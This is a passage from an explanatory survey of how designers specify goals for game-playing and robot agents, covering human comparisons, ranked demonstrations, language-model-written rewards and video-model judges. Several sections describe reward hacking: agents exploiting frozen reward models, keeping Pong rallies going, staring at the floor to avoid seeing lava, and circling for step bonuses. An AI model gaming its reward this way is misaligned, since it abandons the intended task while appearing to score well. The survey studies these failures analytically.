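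Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the game's reward with people's judgements. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't perform it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of play, so asking people to score every step would take far too much of their time. So they trained a reward model, a network that learns from a modest number of judgements and then scores the rest of the play.

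Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays and trains on the reward model's current output. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from this play, and a person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or can't be compared. The reward model trains on all the answers so far. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

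The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities of winning. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the noisily rational model again, applied to clips instead of key presses. Suppose the paddle in Catcher gets under the fruit in clip A and just misses it in clip B, and the predicted rewards add up to 0.8 for A and −0.7 for B. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, that the person prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.2 if the person chose A and 1.7 if they chose B, so an unexpected answer changes the network more.

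People also sometimes hit the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 82% to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05, or 79%. The adjustment matters most when the clips are very different. If the totals differ by 10, a wrong answer produces a loss of 10 under the plain formula but only 3 under the adjusted one, so it distorts the reward model much less.

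The researchers tried this on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's play. The agents improved substantially at most of the games, and in some they matched or beat agents trained on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the same algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score counts only cars the agent has already passed.

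The researchers also trained behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the examples do not show that an untrained user could do the same. The backflip is still a good case for judging over showing, since most people would not know which joints to move. The Enduro behaviour is a weaker case, because anyone who can play the game could probably demonstrate it.

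Comparisons could teach an agent to move in short taps like the cautious beginner in Catcher, because a two-second clip shows how the paddle moves. But they could not easily teach it to miss one fruit in five, because a person who sees one catch and one miss can only prefer one or call them equal, not specify how often each should happen. If the reward model gives catches the higher reward, an agent trained on it will try to catch everything.

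### Nine Atari games with both kinds of data

Comparisons have two weaknesses that demonstrations might fix. An agent that starts from random play produces clips that look much the same, so a judge has little basis for preferring one over another. Each answer also contains very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the total at a few hundred bits per hour, while a demonstrator chooses among 18 actions about 15 times a second.

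They therefore combined demonstrations with judgments of play. The agent first learns to imitate an expert's recorded play using DQfD's method, then plays the game itself. A judge compares pairs of 1.7-second clips from this play, and a reward model trains on the judge's answers. The agent trains on the rewards this model predicts while the judge compares new clips. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start, and smaller schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In some runs, the software also created comparisons automatically by pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as better.

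The researchers tested this on nine games and blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not simply read it. In most runs, the judge was a program that always preferred the clip with more points. With simulated judges, the full schedule and the automatic comparisons, the agents scored as follows:

| Game | Average demonstration | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score (DQfD) |
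|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with about 1,000 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues describe the play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The Pong score of 19 out of a possible 21 is excellent, but the demonstrator had lost by an average of eight points. The Enduro demonstrations were also poor, and the agent did better without them. In the six games where the demonstrator played well, the agent never came close to surpassing the demonstrator. Imitation alone can't exceed the demonstrator,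 and adding comparisons removed that limit only where the demonstrator was weak.

Demonstrations made the largest difference in games that are hard to explore. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

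Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The researchers assumed that a judge makes 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations for a game took between 12 and 84 minutes. An hour of demonstration could therefore replace several hours of judging, if someone could play the game well.

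Recorded demonstrations lead the agent to parts of the game it would never find by itself, and it then learns from comparisons which of its own attempts are better. In Private Eye, however, comparisons seriously damaged the imitating agent's play unless the software also used the demonstrations to generate comparisons.

Comparisons also convey little about how much better one outcome is than another. A judge gives the same answer when comparing 10 points with 11 as when comparing 10 with 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this made it hard for the reward model to learn that bringing rescued divers to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies. The researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent could earn more by shooting than it lost when the submarine ran out of oxygen, so it never learned to surface.

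### Human judges and simulated ones

Simulated judges let researchers run experiments without collecting human answers, but they give the method an advantage because their answers are computed from the game score, without human error. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers usually worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer simulated answers. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison for their combined method, with contractors as the human judges. The contractors' answers led to better results than simulated ones only in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

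Part of the reason was that the contractors carelessly gave the wrong answer on 5–10% of pairs. This made little difference in most games but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, where few clips contain any reward to learn from. The rest was that the contractors had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked clips down when the character died, which the game's score does not do, and the agent learned to do very little. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent learned to sometimes let the ball go because the restart offered an easy hit.

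The judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in the clip, but they also tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. As a result, agents got stuck repeating themselves around the places that had earned approval. Rewarding partial progress had the same effect on the hungry agent that stood and drank.

These results use the Atari score to evaluate the human judges, but a person who dislikes seeing the character die may want something other than a high score, though probably not a character that stands still. Each contractor experiment ran only once per game, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The claims about halving human time are based on simulated answers, and an hour of real judging is probably less useful than they suggest.

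### Exploiting a learned reward

A reward model is accurate only for the kinds of play it was trained on, so an agent can hack it just as it can hack a hand-written reward. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though its reward model was good from the start. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

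Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned to penalize losing a point but not to reward winning one. The agent then kept the ball in play indefinitely, repeating the same movements.

In the original runs, the agent and the reward model changed together. Once the agent used a loophole regularly, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewarded it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score fall for a while as the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. This correction requires a judge throughout training, just as DAgger requires a demonstrator. The judge must also be able to recognise the exploit in a clip less than two seconds long, which is easy when a character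 is stuck in a corner but harder when its strategy drifts slowly.

### Learning from bad demonstrations in order

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method meant to surpass the demonstrator without a judge watching the training. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly the best possible play, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor agent. T-REX instead takes several recordings ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. In Breakout, if recordings with more broken bricks rank higher, the reward should keep rising as the agent breaks more bricks than any recording shows.

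T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry formula with recordings in place of the agent's clips. For every pair in which recording j ranks above recording i, it adds

−log [exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))]

to the loss. If the network gives the worse recording a total of 5 and the better one 4, it assigns the true order a probability of only 27% and the loss is 1.3. If training changes the totals to 5 and 7, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

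Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, far too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of shorter clips from the recordings, and each clip gets the rank of the recording it came from. Some clips are ranked wrongly, since a bad game can include a few seconds of good play. In each pair, the clip from the better recording never starts earlier in the game than the other clip, which encourages a reward that grows as the game progresses.

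For eight Atari games, the researchers recorded partly trained agents and ranked the recordings by their true scores. In a second test, they showed the same recordings in pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the majority's choices instead. The T-REX scores are averages from the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' choices |
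|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, more than doubling its score in four. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method failed to learn a good policy in any of the eight, consistent with Tucker and colleagues' earlier findings. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with every alien destroyed, although no recording had got that far. The workers' choices agreed with the true ranking on between 59% and 88% of pairs, and they were still good enough in five games. They were least accurate in Enduro, where the agent scored nothing.

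Most of the recordings were very bad, though, so beating them did not require good play. The Seaquest agent scored 747 points, about 1% of the average for Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrator. Trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by score, T-REX beat the best recording in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It fell well short in Ms. Pac-Man and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, these are maze games in which the player has to balance several aims.

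T-REX finishes learning the reward before the agent starts to train, so nobody corrects the reward during training. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones, a problem similar to the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw. The agent got its huge Q*bert scores by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that earns many points but appears in none of the recordings. The learned reward predicted Q*bert scores poorly, so the result was partly luck.

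When the ranking comes from the true score, T-REX still depends on the reward it is supposed to replace, though only to put 12 recordings in order. With three simulated robots, the researchers instead ranked recordings of a learning agent by date, assuming that later attempts were better, and mostly got comparable results. A person learning a new game could supply such a ranking by recording every session. T-REX works badly for a designer who wants a cautious beginner, because ranking the recordings by score would train the agent to stop being a beginner. Ranking them by caution instead might produce an agent more timid than any real player.

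### Newer ways of combining the data

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, which is still the usual order. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises such pipelines because their multiple stages complicate training. The main alternative adds comparisons to adversarial imitation and trains one reward model on both kinds of data. The same paper warns that the two losses may then conflict. For example, if the agent finds a better move than the demonstrator's, a judge will approve of it, but the discriminator will mark it as unlike the demonstrations.

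*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, an algorithm that treats all feedback, including demonstrations, as statements that one stretch of play is better than others. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent does, a deliberately bad one ranks below it, and people can also rank demonstrations against each other. The reward model is trained to give the better item a high probability of being chosen over all the worse ones together. If a demonstration has a total reward of 2 and three stretches of the agent's play have totals of 1, 0 and 0, that probability is e²/(e² + e + 1 + 1), or 61%.

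On four simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander and a running robot, LEOPARD clearly outperformed both the usual two-stage approach and the adversarial one. Good demonstrations alone were the best feedback on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on another, and a mixture of every feedback type on the fourth. Programs supplied all the feedback, and none of the tasks was a video game.

LEOPARD ranks a good demonstration above anything the agent does, now or later, which is wrong once the agent surpasses the demonstrator. Its experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had already found a milder version of it in Breakout. Their demonstrator never used the best tactic, tunneling through the bricks to bounce the ball behind them, and automatically preferring the demonstrations lowered the agent's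 score.

Another possibility is to keep the game's reward and use people's judgements only for what it leaves out. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the two at every step:

r = r_env + λr_H

Here r_env is the environment's reward, r_H is the output of a model trained on human preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Combining the two suits cases where people want a safer policy than the one with the highest score. A racing designer could use the game's reward for speed and have people judge sportsmanship, which Gran Turismo Sophy's designers had to approximate with penalties for contact. The designer would still have to choose λ, which is as hard as choosing the size of those penalties.

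## Describing the behaviour and letting a language model write the reward

A designer who can neither code a good reward nor play the game well can usually still describe the behaviour they want in a sentence or two. A reward function is a short program, and language models are good at writing short programs. If a model can turn the description into a reward, the designer doesn't have to write the code or record play. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built *Eureka*, an influential system based on this idea. They object that inverse reinforcement learning needs expensive expert data and produces a reward nobody can read, whereas people can read and edit the reward code a language model writes.

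### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka starts with a short task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows the language model, GPT-4, which quantities a reward could use, such as the position of each fingertip of a robot hand. The search then repeats five steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one.
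3. A fitness function, F, scores each agent on the actual task.
4. The software picks the best reward and reports how F and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The language model reads the report and writes 16 revised versions.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, and generated 400 reward functions per task in total. The term-by-term report matters because F alone doesn't show why a reward failed. If one term stays flat throughout training, the model can rescale or drop it. When the researchers gave the model only F, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

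In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The reward included the term exp(−cd), where d measures how far the object is from the target, and the model raised c from 20 to 30. At d = 0.05, this lowers the term from 0.37 to 0.22, so the hand has to turn the object closer to the target to earn the same reward. The model also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. A human designer working by trial and error would make similar changes.

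Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, none of them a video game. They report that its rewards were better than those written by the researchers who created the tasks on 83% of them. Their breakdown counts 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the human reward, so the 83% seems to include ties. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka chose its rewards using F, the same measure Ma and colleagues used for the comparison.

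Eureka also improved human-written rewards when it started from them, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the experiment with the hungry agent, where most participants ranked the four situations sensibly but then chose numbers that could make the agent stand and drink.

### The measure that Eureka needs

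Eureka searches for the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R. Somebody has to supply F. In these experiments it came with the benchmark, and for 20 of the tasks it was a simple test of whether the robot had succeeded. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping but not the choice of goal. This is still useful because a success test is often a few lines long, while good shaping can take weeks. But Eureka doesn't help someone who wants an agent to play Catcher like a cautious beginner and has no F that measures this.

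Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may be missing or may not match what people want. In those cases, they propose having a person watch the trained agent and type what should change. They used this method to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of it beside an agent from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower. As in Christiano and colleagues' method, the person judges the agent's play, but here they give reasons instead of choosing between clips.

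Eureka's successors have mostly kept F and improved the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the rewards in a tree so that the search can go back to an earlier version when revisions stop helping. In hard tasks the first rewards often score almost zero on F, so RF-Agent also has the language model estimate how likely each reward is to produce expert behaviour. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of reward terms that worked and builds new rewards from it. On 17 robot tasks, it beat strong earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

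### Looking away from the lava

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Minecraft. GPT-4 writes the reward code, checks it for mistakes, and suggests changes based on records of failed episodes. The code can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, as well as the agent's health, past positions and inventory changes.

The researchers did not let the model choose the size of the rewards. It writes one function for final success or disaster and another for progress, and the system keeps only their signs:

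R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Using only the sign means the model doesn't have to tune weights, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. If every step of movement counts as progress, ten steps earn as much as finding a diamond, and an episode of the diamond search can last 60,000 steps.

An early reward for that search encouraged movement, so the agent learned to pace back and forth. The model rewrote the reward to favour places the agent had not visited. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty whenever lava stayed in view. The agent learned to stare at the ceiling or the floor, which kept lava out of view but also stopped it from exploring. After the model restricted how far the agent could look up or down, the agent learned to turn left or right and keep searching.

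In the full task, which starts on the surface without tools, agents obtained a diamond 36.5% of the time. The language model's first drafts of the reward had the same sort of loopholes as human drafts, but the model could use the failures to fix the code without a programmer. This was possible because Li and colleagues had already defined success. In the search task, for example, the agent succeeds when diamond ore is in view and less than two units away.

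### How often the first draft fails

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong when a model writes only a few rewards instead of hundreds. Their main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby squares. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The built-in reward comes only at the end.

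A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote each reward from a description of the task. In one condition, agents trained on its first attempt. In another, an agent practised for 500 episodes and software checked the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, the software warned that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing. The model could revise its code up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

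| Task | No added reward | One attempt | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The refined rewards did very well on the first two tasks. On KeyCorridor they were about three times as successful as the researchers' own reward, but that result was unstable, and five new runs of the same method averaged only 55%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward at all.

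Repeated bonuses caused some of the worst failures. One reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, finishing only about 5% of its episodes. The model also misread the game's interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions or trying to read information the game does not provide. Better instructions largely solved this problem. When the researchers described every action and data field in full, all the rewards they tested passed automatic checks for such errors.

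### Was it the feedback or the advice?

In the refined condition, the model got a second attempt and a list of common mistakes in reward design, which the one-attempt prompt lacked. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the specific warnings and told the model only how well the agent had scored, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they restored only the list, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from general advice, which a designer could give before the first attempt.

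The researchers then gave the one-attempt condition the same advice and the full description of the interface. They ran this comparison with Haiku and two stronger models, again with ten runs each:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
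| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the greater chance of a lucky result when making six comparisons. That is weak evidence that refinement is useless, because ten runs are too few to detect even quite large effects. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, refinement helped in four runs and made no difference in six. When only four runs differ, the test the researchers used can't produce a p-value below 0.125, even if all four differ in the same direction, and the usual threshold is 0.05. The table is better evidence that a strong model with good instructions often writes a usable reward at the first attempt, at least for a small game with clear steps.

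Trying several rewards may work as well as diagnosing one. Using the same number of model calls and training episodes as diagnosis, the researchers had Haiku write two rewards, revise the better one twice and keep the best version. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, slightly ahead of diagnosis on both, though the differences could be due to chance. The result makes sense on DoorKey-8×8, where performance varied greatly between rewards written from the same prompt but little between training runs on the same reward.

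The warnings also depended on a test for success, but the simulated running and hopping tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing reward terms that had been helping.

### Models that watch and judge

A model that can watch video might replace the success test. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. The researchers tried it in ASKA, a Viking survival game they had left out of its earlier training. They wanted it to improve there without new demonstrations or reward code.

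In the full SIMA 2 system, one copy of Google's Gemini model sets tasks that look achievable from the agent's current position. Another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings, so human judgement shaped the reward once rather than separately for each task.

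On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, SIMA 2's scores rose with each round of training until they passed 50 across the whole set, and some exceeded those of human players. However, Gemini assigned the scores, so they would also rise if the agent learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Agents exploited frozen reward models in this way in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

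Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, used a video model to specify style, though for simulated robots, not games. A typical request was to make a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab, keeping its body low and stable. They point out that a robot told to trot may earn plenty of reward for forward speed by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. Anyone watching can see this, but it may not show up in training statistics.

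ROOT resembles Eureka without F. A language model writes a reward, a new agent trains on it, and a video model describes how the result differs from the request. ROOT stores every attempt, including failures, in a tree. Three copies of the language model then choose which earlier reward to revise and how, with one proposing, one criticising and one deciding. Both the stored attempts and the video feedback seem to matter. On three tasks, average accuracy on measures of leg coordination fell from 51% to 11% without the stored attempts, and to 2% without either.

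People preferred ROOT's results to those of earlier methods in 51–63% of pairs across three behaviours, a modest advantage. The researchers also had three other video models rate the robots' style from 1 to 5, but some ratings were badly wrong. One earlier method got 3.94 for trotting, even though its robot scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating its legs and moving smoothly. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish that a robot is moving correctly.

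A designer who wants an agent to play Catcher like a cautious beginner could write that the paddle should wait, move in short taps, overshoot and sometimes miss. A language model would probably turn this description into the same speed penalties and waiting bonuses that fail when a person writes them. A video model might detect that the resulting play looked nothing like a beginner's, but it would need information about how beginners overshoot, which the designer's description does not contain.

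### Who writes the tests in GTAGym

Researchers still write success tests by hand when they want results they can trust. For *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 150 tasks from the crime game Grand Theft Auto V. They watched walkthrough videos, split 75 missions into stages by hand, and specified the goal and constraints of each stage. They rebuilt most of the tasks in a simpler 3D world, where code can read the exact position and speed of everything.

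A player can understand "stop that car" without exact numbers, but a program that gives the reward needs them. In their test for stopping another car, the player has to hit the car head-on and then keep blocking it. The other car's speed must stay at or below 3 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, while the player stays in front, less than 2.5 metres away and moving at no more than 4 metres per second. The researchers measure the effect of braking over time so that a car slowing down for a corner does not count as stopped.

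They also wrote a reward for training. For walking tasks it is

R = S + 0.3(1 − S)P − 0.1L

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, P is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agent has covered, and L is 1 if the attempt took more than 100 rounds of action. An agent that gets halfway within 100 rounds earns 0.15. A slow success earns 0.9 and a failure can never earn more than 0.3, so partial progress is never worth more than finishing. Software generated 50 practice tasks from templates, and the same rule scored all of them. Training on these tasks raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, from 54.2% to 72.9% on separate walking tasks. In the real game, it rose from 15% to 23%.

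### Giving the goal at play time

The strongest models in Chen and colleagues' tests had no training on these rewards. They read an instruction in the first screenshot and played. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 70.9% of the tasks, while people completed 89.8%. The game normally paused while a model decided what to do. Without the pauses, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 39.8% of the 3D tasks, down from 62.1%, and failed every attempt to follow, stop or escape from others.

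Giving an instruction is easier than writing a reward or recording a demonstration. The success tests in GTAGym measured these models' results but did not guide their play. But the models had already learned from other data and rewards, and an instruction works only if that training taught them enough to carry it out. In *SIMA 2*, ordinary Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of game tasks. SIMA 2 came close to human players on many of them after training on human recordings and then reinforcement learning on tasks with coded success checks. A user who types "chop down a tree" doesn't have to supply recordings or checks, because other people made them beforehand.

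The puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score depends on how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people. The paper separates results from the official contest, where systems play undisclosed games offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, from results for the leading companies' models. Those models play the public games through online services, without those limits or a standard check on their scores. In both cases, a winning agent has worked out the goal without being told, but the game's designers still programmed that goal. Nothing on the screen in Catcher would lead a model to play like a cautious beginner, so a person who wanted that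 would still have to ask for it.

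## Whether demonstrations are easier to supply than rewards

Tucker and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to demonstrate a behaviour than to design a reward for it. To test this, a study could have the same people do both for the same game, time them, and compare the resulting agents. A search found no such study. Studies of human effort tend to compare two versions of one approach. For example, *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a study comparing the workload of full demonstrations with that of partial ones, in which the person steps in when necessary. Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made rewards in 90-minute sessions, but none of them wrote a reward or played a game.

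"Easier" can refer to at least four costs:

| Cost | Writing a reward | Giving demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Programming, and knowing how training will use the numbers | Playing the game in the desired way |
| Human time | Writing and testing code | Playing, and discarding bad recordings |
| Equipment and access | Code that reads events or positions from the game | Software that records the screen or game state, and usually the keys |
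| Corrections | Finding the faulty term, rewriting it and retraining | Playing more, or taking over when the agent goes wrong |

An engineer who knows a game's code can write a reward without being good at the game. A player with no programming experience can't write one, but may need only a few minutes to demonstrate the behavior they want. The cautious beginner in Catcher is an unusual case because the demonstrator has to lack skill, which an engineer who has tested the game for months would have to fake.

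### Rules that people could follow but not write

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of packing boxes, *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025). The researchers showed 35 people eight arrangements of red, green and blue objects that all obeyed the same 12 rules. One such rule might be that every red object touches another red object to its north or south. Each participant arranged eight sets of objects in the same way and described the patterns in English. The researchers then taught them a formal language for such rules and asked them to write the patterns in it.

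An algorithm also inferred rules from each participant's eight arrangements. It listed the rules that held in all of them, then kept those that random placement would have satisfied less than 5% of the time. The inferred lists included an average of 92% of the 12 original rules, compared with 61% for the English descriptions and 28% for the formal ones. Only 3% of participants mentioned the three most neglected rules in English, but the algorithm recovered each of them from at least 74% of participants' arrangements.

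A computer then arranged objects using each participant's inferred rules and, separately, the rules they had written. Participants generally agreed that the arrangement based on the inferred rules matched their own and disagreed that the one based on their written rules did.

This is good evidence that people can follow a pattern without being able to state it, and the case for demonstrations depends on that. But the participants had only just learned the formal language, and an engineer who used it every day would probably do better. The percentages also don't account for any extra rules that the algorithm inferred by mistake. Cuellar and colleagues did not compare how long the methods took. A rule that an arrangement either satisfies or breaks is also simpler than a reward, which has to balance different aims.

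### How long people take to write a reward

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives one of the few measured times. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the simulated one-legged robot's backflip, which they had also taught it with under an hour of comparisons. Their reward was

backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

where "effort" combines the force at each joint with the joint's speed. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. This is one behaviour and one team of experts, and the alternative was judging, not demonstrating.

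Much of the work of designing a reward is finding numbers that suit more than one situation. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, recruited 30 people online to tune rewards for moving around a grid, and 60 to tune rewards for a simulated robot arm. Participants adjusted sliders, such as one for how far the arm should stay from a person's head, until the path matched one on the screen. In one condition, they had to find a single reward that worked in all the training environments. In the other, they tuned a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combined them.

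The algorithm again uses the noisily rational model, now applied to the designer. It assumes that designers usually choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they are working on, then infers a true reward that would explain all their choices. Tuning one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and the combined reward also worked better in new environments. A game designer might therefore find a reward for one level quickly and spend most of the time making it work in the others. In the grid experiments, however, the time saving was significant only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine.

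Participants in these experiments did not need to program, because the researchers had already coded the features and the simulator. Participants could also see the path they were trying to produce, so in effect they already had a demonstration and spent their time turning it into numbers.

People do worse when they have to write code in a hurry. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants had limited time to code their knowledge into a program learning to play Mario. With each of three methods, between 10 and 13 of the 16 agents were flawed, and on average the learner did better without any help. The researchers suspected that the time limit was the main cause, since participants spent some of it waiting to see how their agents performed. Booth and colleagues' participants, who had an hour and a much simpler game, also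 often wrote faulty rewards.

### Electronic Arts and its level designers

Level designers usually know their game well but little about machine learning, so demonstrations ought to help them. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that trains agents to test a level while its designer is still changing it. The designer plays the level, and an agent trains on the recording with DAgger. If the agent goes wrong, the designer takes over and shows it what to do.

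The researchers compared this agent with two trained by reinforcement learning. One had a simple reward, which the paper describes in one place as based on distance to the goal and in another as sparse. The other had a dense, hand-tuned reward that led it through a series of intermediate goals. There were three tasks in a 3D test game:

- **Door:** press a button to open a door and reach the goal behind it, then do the same after the researchers change the level.
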